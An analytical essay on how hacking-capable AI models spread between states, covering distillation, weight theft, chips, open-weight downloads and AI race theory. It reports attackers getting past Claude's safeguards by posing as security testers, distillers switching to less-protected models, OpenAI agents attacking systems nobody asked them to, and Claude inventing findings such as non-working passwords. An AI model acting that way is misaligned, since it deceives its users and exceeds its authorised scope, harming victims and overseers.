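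Secrecy slows this route. The leading American developers publish much less about their methods than they used to, and a rival cannot look up how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. Engineers who change employers take some of this knowledge with them, mostly legally but sometimes by theft. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, one engineer knows only part of how a frontier model is made, and the new employer also needs chips and the rest of the team to use that knowledge.

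### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model it has never had in its possession. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The developer collects a large number of tasks in the area it wants to improve, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the teacher's reasoning where it can get it.
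3. It throws out the bad answers.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself, adjusting the student's parameters each time its prediction differs from what the teacher wrote.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The student then learns from its own successes as well as by imitation, so it could in principle surpass its teacher at some tasks. CNAS points out that grading matters most for hard problems. Any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a whole program still works after being rewritten in another programming language.

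Developers everywhere use distillation, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies using American models they are not allowed to access. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese users go through resellers, who open accounts under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much higher figures.

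| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none reported | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

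Part of the increase may reflect better detection. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies, and exclude anything Anthropic missed and anything the companies took from other American developers.

Even the February total is large for this purpose. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Epoch AI estimates that all the example solutions DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, the model that made it famous in 2025, came to 6.4 billion tokens. The companies will have discarded many of the exchanges, but they had far more material than they needed for a training set of that size.

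Distillation can begin as soon as a model is on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The copier must then train its own model on the outputs, so the full delay is probably weeks or months.

The resale market also makes distillation hard to stop. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China use it to get American models at 70% to 90% below official prices, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Some resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data. Closing one reseller therefore achieves little, because ordinary customers will pay another one for access.

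### The accusation and the reply

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe Beijing tacitly encourages it without directing it. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its Kimi models.

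China rejected the accusation the next day. A spokesperson for its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, objects that the agencies published no evidence.

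The Chinese side has good precedents for calling the technique ordinary. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that American universities trained on output from OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites Composer 2, a programming model that the American company behind Cursor built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 is a weaker precedent because Moonshot AI had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, and Anthropic had not done the same with Claude.

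The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale, the concealment and the access to restricted services, and the commerce ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts in its reply. The dispute makes little difference to a bank, because if distillation shortens the time before a hostile state has a dangerous model, it does so whether or not it is theft.

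### How much distillation explains

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gain from distilling American models. Measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders lack the necessary models and data. CNAS instead argues mainly from the companies' behaviour, reasoning that competent companies in a fierce market would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not help. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, also found that Chinese developers were adopting increasingly sophisticated ways to use American outputs.

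That shows distillation is useful to them, but not that they depend on it. Chan thinks it can improve a model only so much, and that the Chinese companies' published research contains real innovations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also doubted that the abilities of distilled models will hold up over time. A developer that relies on copying will also tend to stay behind the model it copies.

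Kimi K3 did well on general tests but never built a complete exploit in the British and American evaluation of its cyber capability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit-building for a student model to learn from.

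Anthropic's own experiments partly contradict this. The company found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous capabilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. Both findings could be true if general distillation makes a model a better hacker but doesn't take it as far as complete exploits, which would then need targeted training.

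Z.ai appears to have done that training. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers collected solutions to hacking exercises from American models before releasing GLM-5.3. They tried Fable first but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, both of which they considered less well protected. The other company's model supplied the solutions, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded them.

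Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. If there were none, Z.ai matched Mythos Preview at building exploits without distilling it. Withholding a dangerous model from the public therefore does not stop the capability from spreading if a competitor sells something nearly as good with weaker safeguards.

### Stealing the model itself

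Stealing a model's parameters would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief gets the complete capability immediately, without a training run. The thief can also study the model, remove its safeguards and continue training it. The files holding GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up 0.75 to 1.5 terabytes, depending on the number format, and would fit on an ordinary portable drive. American developers do not publish the size of their best models, but even a model ten times the size of GLM-5.3 would fit on a handful of drives.

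The obstacle is getting access to the files. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes against disloyal employees to protect them, and that distillation is attractive partly because it avoids these defences. The American accusations against the six Chinese companies concern model outputs, and the indictment of the Google engineer concerned trade secrets. Neither is evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's parameters.

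The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice the copying. The measured lag is evidence against a successful theft by the leading Chinese companies. If one of them had taken Mythos Preview's parameters in the spring and used them in its products, its next public model should have been much better than Kimi K3 was in July. But the lag is not evidence against theft by an intelligence service that kept the model for itself.

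A stolen model also goes out of date. To keep up, the thief must steal the next version or improve the one it has. An older model may still be good enough to attack software whose owners are slow to repair it.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Every route that involves training needs advanced AI chips. The best ones come from the American company Nvidia, and the US bans their export to China. A developer's supply of chips determines how much it can train, how quickly it can try out ideas and how many customers it can serve, though chips alone don't give it a dangerous capability.

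American officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a set of comments by three fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Chris McGuire, notes that DeepSeek's technical report does not name the chips it used, although the report on its previous main model did. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot AI had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are also under export controls.

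Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. Moonshot AI seems to depend on this a good deal. It usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A longer interval would increase its lag. With yearly releases, a model that was four months behind when it came out would be about 16 months behind just before the next one.

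In November, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that tightens Chinese developers' access to chips, while American AI companies were cracking down on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods that these developers have long relied on. The published figures for how far Chinese models lag behind American ones all predate the rule, so they may understate the lag in 2027.

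The slowest option is for China to make its own chips. Chan reports that domestic chips had 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, compared with a tenth or less before 2023, and that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest chip in 2026. But Chinese factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. They use older machines and repeat the printing step several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

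McGuire and Chan disagree about how much the export controls achieve. McGuire says they helped produce an American lead of about seven months and thinks closing the loopholes could extend it to years. Chan agrees that they have slowed China in the near term but expects them to speed up its chip industry in the long run. Moonshot AI's own forecast supports McGuire on the near term. The near term matters more for the officials' argument, because they described a danger on a timescale of months.

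The controls do much less to prevent the use of a finished model. In April, DeepSeek said that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most of its customers, but a hacking unit would need far fewer chips because it has no customers to serve. Each of V4-Pro's runs on the AI Security Institute's simulated network cost little more than a dollar, so a state could make thousands of attempts with a tiny fraction of the computing power of a company like DeepSeek.

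### Downloading what someone else built

A state that trains no models of its own can still get an open-weight model within hours of its publication. Hugging Face, the main site for such models, recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month and listed 37 compressed versions, which run on less powerful hardware with some loss of quality. Some downloads are repeated or automated, so the number of users is smaller.

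Downloading a model's weights transfers the whole capability, just as stealing them would, and is usually legal. The user can then remove the safety training and refine the model for particular targets.

Hardware is a modest obstacle. A model of this size needs a server with several AI chips, which is expensive for a hobbyist but trivial for a government, even one under sanctions.

Lack of skill is a larger obstacle. A security consultant told Axios in June that much of the AI-generated malware he had seen in real use was poor, and that attackers were not yet skilled enough with these models to do what they wanted. He said this two months before the release of GLM-5.3, which needs less help from its user. He was also talking about hackers in general, most of whom have far less training than a military or intelligence unit.

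### Are complex weapons a good comparison?

Political scientists have long asked why only some military technologies spread, and two of their theories suggest that step two of the argument is too pessimistic.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy. Before the First World War, Germany could quickly build battleships to rival Britain's because much of the necessary knowledge was available to any industrial power. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage. Plans and data were not enough because much of the knowledge was undocumented. Engineers and suppliers had gained it over decades of solving problems, and China had to develop that experience for itself.

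This fits the making of AI chips very well, and the training of frontier models less well. China knows in outline how ASML's machines work and has spent heavily to reproduce them, but still cannot make them commercially. Training frontier models takes experienced engineers and a lot of trial and error, but Chinese companies already have such engineers and have stayed within months of the frontier.

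The theory does not fit copying a finished model. Someone who copies a model's parameters has a working model that performs exactly like the original, whereas someone who steals the plans of an F-22 still has to build the aircraft. The experience that went into making the model is already in the file. The theory still partly applies after the copy, since a state that does not understand how the model was made will find it hard to build the next one.

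In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers spread slowly because they are expensive and a navy must be able to reorganise itself around them. When an innovation is cheap but requires a new way of working, younger organisations may adopt it where rich, established ones fail to.

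A downloaded model costs almost nothing, so on this theory which states benefit should depend on their organisation. That seems right, but it offers defenders limited comfort, because a state that already runs a hacking unit has people who choose targets, break into networks and use what they find. Adding a model to their work is a smaller change than building a carrier fleet. The model also replaces some of the skill the unit would otherwise need. For example, Anthropic engineers without security training used a model to get a working exploit overnight.

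Horowitz has since applied the same idea to AI, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' comments on DeepSeek V4 that turning AI into national power takes "good-enough solutions that can be deployed quickly and at scale" and organisations that adapt quickly. By that measure, a cheap open-weight model four months behind the frontier could be more useful to a hostile state than a better one it can barely run.

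The remaining reason to expect slow diffusion, China's shortage of computing power, has the same limit as Gilli and Gilli's theory. The shortage slows the training of new models and makes it hard to offer them to millions of people, but it does little to stop a government from running a copy of an existing model.

### States that build and states that obtain

Only the United States and China have shown that they can build models at or near the frontier. The second step of the officials' argument is largely correct for China, which has several routes to a comparable model. Blocking one route would lengthen China's lag but probably not prevent such a model. Blocking several at once, as the US began trying to do in November, could have a larger effect.

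Russia, Iran and North Korea are in a different position. The officials' reasoning, that a company in a hostile country could build what an American company had built, does not fit them well, because they have no known developer near the frontier. They can still obtain a comparable model, and the time this takes depends mainly on Chinese companies:

time to obtain = the builder's lag + its delay before publishing + time to put the model to use

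For exploit-building, Z.ai's lag was about four months and its delay was two weeks. A state with no AI industry could therefore have had the capability less than five months after Anthropic announced it, though its people would also have needed time to learn to use it.

This also makes such states dependent on Chinese companies. If those companies stopped publishing their best models, or Beijing told them to stop, these states would have to work with the last published version. They could improve it through post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, but they would need chips, engineers and probably a stronger model to learn from. For now, Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to keep publishing, because free models win them users around the world. In June, Z.ai's founder said the company would likely have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year.

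States that use a Chinese model through its developer's service, instead of downloading it, also risk having their data passed to another company. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database to an American company.

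## Why competing states build, hide and hurry

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their software before anyone attacked it. The step looked less reassuring to people outside that group, because a company that finds thousands of flaws in widely used software can report them for repair or pass them to an intelligence service, and a Chinese official cannot check which it does. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. One state's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe, the second responds in kind, and the first takes the response as confirmation of the threat. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict.

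AI models that search for software flaws make the dilemma worse because attackers and defenders use them in the same way. The two differ only in whether they then repair the flaws or exploit them, and outsiders seldom see which they do.

### The alarm in Beijing

The officials at the April meetings feared a model from a hostile state, and Chinese officials and executives feared the American model for much the same reasons.

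On 16 June, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a wealth-management forum held a seminar on the financial risks of Mythos. Nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Bessent and Powell had called in the heads of American banks over the same model. Large American banks could test Mythos Preview on their own systems, but Chinese banks could not.

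In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen was writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen warned that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in large numbers, connect them into attack paths and endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not discuss China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Apart from the country names, the warning is much like the officials' reasoning in April.

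Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied it to China even for ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* describes a speech in which Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos's abilities the "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era". Zhou said China needed an equivalent, because nuclear war had been deterred by both sides having the weapons. Zhou also warned of "one-sided transparency", in which the US could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China stayed blind. Zhou estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, but 360 wanted to start searching for flaws immediately and make up for the weaker models with better tools around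 them.

Sacks suspects that alarm is good for Anthropic's business, and the same suspicion applies to Zhou, who sells security software. The nuclear comparison also has a serious weakness. Deterrence requires a state to reveal some of its strength. A state can show that it has a warhead without losing it, but if it shows an exploit, the other side can repair the flaw. States therefore have good reason to hide what they can do, and their rivals have to guess.

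In June, the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government had to use export-control law because it had no law specific to AI. Zhou took the ban on Fable 5 as further proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute, similarly calls the restricted release of Mythos Preview an "exclusive AI club" in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), and concludes that technological independence has become more urgent for China. Anthropic and the US government restricted access to keep a dangerous capability from people who might misuse it, but this also gave people in China another reason to build it themselves.

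### A race between two teams

The security dilemma explains why states build. For why they hurry, and what that does to safety, a model from game theory is useful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so

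score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the danger depends on what the teams know.

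Suppose that neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and that both take complete precautions. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 10% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting safety, so both stay at full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

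If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to cut safety, since it will probably lose otherwise. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety of 0.75, so if it wins, it has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. The average risk over all possible pairs of teams is 33%.

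If both teams know both capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. At this level of enmity, the weaker team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.3. The stronger team must cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay level, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6 instead, the stronger team can take full precautions and still win, so the risk is zero. Close races are common enough to bring the average risk to 42%.

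The paper's formulas also give the risk for milder enmity and for more teams, with capabilities again between 0 and 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more enmity or more teams. Surprisingly, knowledge also adds to the danger. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing than when they know something, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. This is a problem for the finance officials, who wanted to know more about what rivals had.

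### What if a small lead does not settle the race?

Two strong assumptions produce these results. The team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both. In their model, a lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory, and they call the strength of this effect the decisiveness of the race. A preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the chance that the first state wins as

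p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is the decisiveness. With m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the smallest lead wins for certain, as in the older model.

Learning about a rival's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than private knowledge. Cutting safety helps a state less when luck also matters. Public knowledge then lets a state that is far ahead or far behind see that it can stop taking risks. In one example in the draft, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of about 6.

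The contest over hacking models looks much less decisive than the race Armstrong and colleagues describe. Z.ai came second by four months, yet its GLM-5.3 can still build exploits. This favours the newer result and more openness about capabilities. But leaders act on how decisive they think the race is. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September, according to Garekar. A government that believes this has a reason to cut corners, even if it is mistaken.

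Dropping the other assumption makes the race look more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk rises with the loser's influence on overall safety. In practice, the follower's influence is large, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, and its safeguards are easy to get around.

In both models, a disaster is an accident that harms everyone, whereas the officials feared a deliberate attack. The models help explain why competitors might neglect testing and safeguards, but they don't address whether a state would attack a bank.

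*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a test of similar pressures on pairs of people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk to the participant, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers conclude that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, and that attitudes to risk alone do not explain them. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it may understate their temptation to choose unsafe development, because the participants bore the risk themselves while a state can impose part of it on others.

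Competition also encourages secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder, and that a race diverts time and money from safety research. Secrecy also leaves each side unsure about the other, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found more dangerous than knowing in most of the races they studied.

### "They will build it anyway"

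The main argument against slowing AI development is that a rival will build the dangerous model anyway. Americans argued over this in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators immediately. Garekar reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's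 Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

Trump dismissed the concerns as a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to Qi (2026) in the Global Times report *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

Spelled out, the argument against slowing down needs four premises:

1. China will build a comparable model whatever the US does.
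2. Slowing down would cost the US much of its lead.
3. Losing that lead would be worse than the dangers of going at full speed.
4. The two countries cannot slow down together.

China's companies were going to improve their models anyway, for commercial reasons, but their pace also depends partly on what the US does. Zhou and Li both cited American actions as reasons for China to hurry, and Z.ai trained on answers from American models before it released GLM-5.3. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) So if American AI advanced more slowly, China's progress would probably slow somewhat too, though nobody knows by how much.

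How much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down depends on how much it slowed. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that means development takes 2% longer, the US would lose about a week per year, which is small beside a lead of four to eight months. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but if only the US delayed that long, it could lose its whole lead.

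To avoid this, Amodei's essay also proposes holding China back. He wants Washington to deny China powerful chips and the machines for making them, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. In cyber defence, a lead also lets defenders use a capability before attackers have it. Mythos Preview came four months before GLM-5.3, and the Glasswing partners could spend that time on repairs. If Anthropic had taken two months longer and Z.ai had not, the partners would have had only half as long. This is the best argument against slowing down alone, and it is stronger for hacking than for most other dangers because the same model that threatens a system can help to repair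 it.

The benefit depends on someone making the repairs. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. It also asks how a slight advantage in a model would become military domination. Amodei's fear is also an argument against racing. If an American company lost control of its agents, its lead over China would not help the victims.

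People who claim that the two countries cannot slow down together usually rely on the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this argument and disputes it. In that argument, each country most wants to race alone and least wants to hold back alone, and both would rather hold back together than race together. But racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

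Whether countries race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. A government that thinks racing is likely to end in disaster even for the winner may prefer holding back together to racing alone. It then does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other side to do the same, and the main problem becomes checking that the other side does. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace AI development deliberately. Leicht and Singer consider verification tools essential but say that the science behind them is at an early stage.

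China's first response was discouraging. Its foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering, and its commerce ministry called it further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan also quotes the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei wanted eventual cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang had a point. Amodei thinks chip controls make it safer for the US to slow down, but to China they look like another way of trying to win the race.

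Leicht and Singer think China may not keep refusing as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Martin reports that, in the same week, China's internet regulator published a voluntary framework that identifies loss of control over AI as a core risk.

David Sacks objected on different grounds, suspecting Anthropic of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors. He told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That advice fits poorly with the argument from competition, because if slowing down would hand victory to China, a voluntary slowdown would do so as surely as a compulsory one.

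The four premises make a reasonable case against a long American pause that China does not join. They make a much weaker case for rejecting outside evaluators or safety tests, which take little time, or for refusing talks about slowing down together.

### Are the two countries running the same race?

The US and China may lack the common goal that a race requires. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policymakers moved in 2021 and 2022 from a general concern about the misuse of AI to a focus on China. US policy then aimed both to help American companies reach AGI first and to slow China down, chiefly through the export controls of October 2022.

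Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI widely. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, reports that the government's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life, and that more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026. Cowhig adds that China plans to advance on all fronts, so the difference is one of emphasis.

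Computing power pushes the two countries in the same directions. By the national shares given earlier, 74% and 14%, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, while the essay on safety rules assumes ten times as much. Either way, China has little hope of winning soon through scale alone. It has more to gain from using efficient methods, learning from American models and putting good-enough models to use.

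Another difference is openness, which complicates the officials' picture of a rival building in secret. China's strongest known hacking model is free to download, while the model that Chinese officials feared was closed to them. Chen criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems" and described AI as an international public good. Publishing models also helps China by spreading its technology, and may influence technical standards abroad. However, a military or intelligence service could still keep the models it builds secret.

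The two countries' aims are closer in hacking. Zhou wanted to match Mythos's capability, which would take far fewer chips than overtaking the US in AI as a whole. The US could therefore keep or widen its overall lead in AI and still face a rival with a comparable model for attacking banks.

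## Which hostile states would use such a model, and for what

Any government can now download a model that builds exploits, but few have a reason to attack a foreign bank. Whether a government would attack one depends on what it wants and what it would lose.

The people who raised the alarm in April feared different attackers. Bloomberg's report mentioned a hostile nation. The White House encouraged banks to check their systems before unspecified hostile actors had similar capabilities, according to bne IntelliNews. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England talked about cyber criminals.

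### Four parties behind one word

"Hostile" can describe a rival government, a group it shelters, a private company under its laws, or anyone who downloads that company's model. Chinese officials would also call the United States hostile.

Z.ai is a private company that wants customers, and it has not behaved like an attacker. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to support state intelligence work, and in January 2025 the US put Z.ai on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The Chinese state could therefore use Z.ai's models in ways the company doesn't intend.

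Contractors do part of China's hacking. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group that ran a scanning platform from 2018 until June 2026, two months before the US Justice Department seized its web domains. The group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. Another firm, with about ten employees, sold hacking software to at least four hacking groups for $44,500 to $74,000, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. Chinese groups also share tools, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Investigators therefore increasingly name the companies that assist an attack instead of a single group, according to *Cyber menu 2025* by Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA.

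Some hackers are hard to place in any of these groups. In its September report, Anthropic describes Chinese speakers who used Claude against roughly 50 organisations and collected documents that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Two of them were undergraduates in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They may have been working for the state, practising for a career, or both.

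Criminals further complicate the question of which states would use such a model. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking group that stole data from hotel-booking and financial technology companies, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group's language doesn't show that Russia protects it. Even a state that shelters criminals may have little control over whom they attack.

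People who download a model may have no connection to its country of origin. Z.ai has acknowledged that it cannot control what they do with GLM-5.3 or how they modify it.

These differences affect deterrence. Washington can threaten Beijing with sanctions if Chinese officers attack an American bank, but that threat would not deter a criminal in a third country who downloaded a Chinese model.

### What each state wants

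The four states that Anthropic named in April as sources of attacks would probably use a strong model in different ways.

| State | Access to strong models | Main known aims | Reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Builds its own, months behind the frontier | Espionage; access to infrastructure for use in a war | Trade, the health of its own banks, fear of escalation |
| Russia | Downloads, or accounts with foreign services | Espionage; sabotage in Ukraine | Risk of war with NATO; sanctions have cut its stake in Western finance |
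| North Korea | Downloads | Theft to fund the state and its weapons | Needs working markets to sell what it steals |
| Iran | Downloads, or accounts with foreign services | Surveillance, espionage, retaliation against enemies | Military retaliation; little stake in Western finance |

Most of the published cases of states hacking with AI are espionage. The best documented case began in September 2025, when hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

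Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. At ten minutes per intrusion, one person could in principle run 6 to 24 at once. In practice the number would be lower, because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that did not work.

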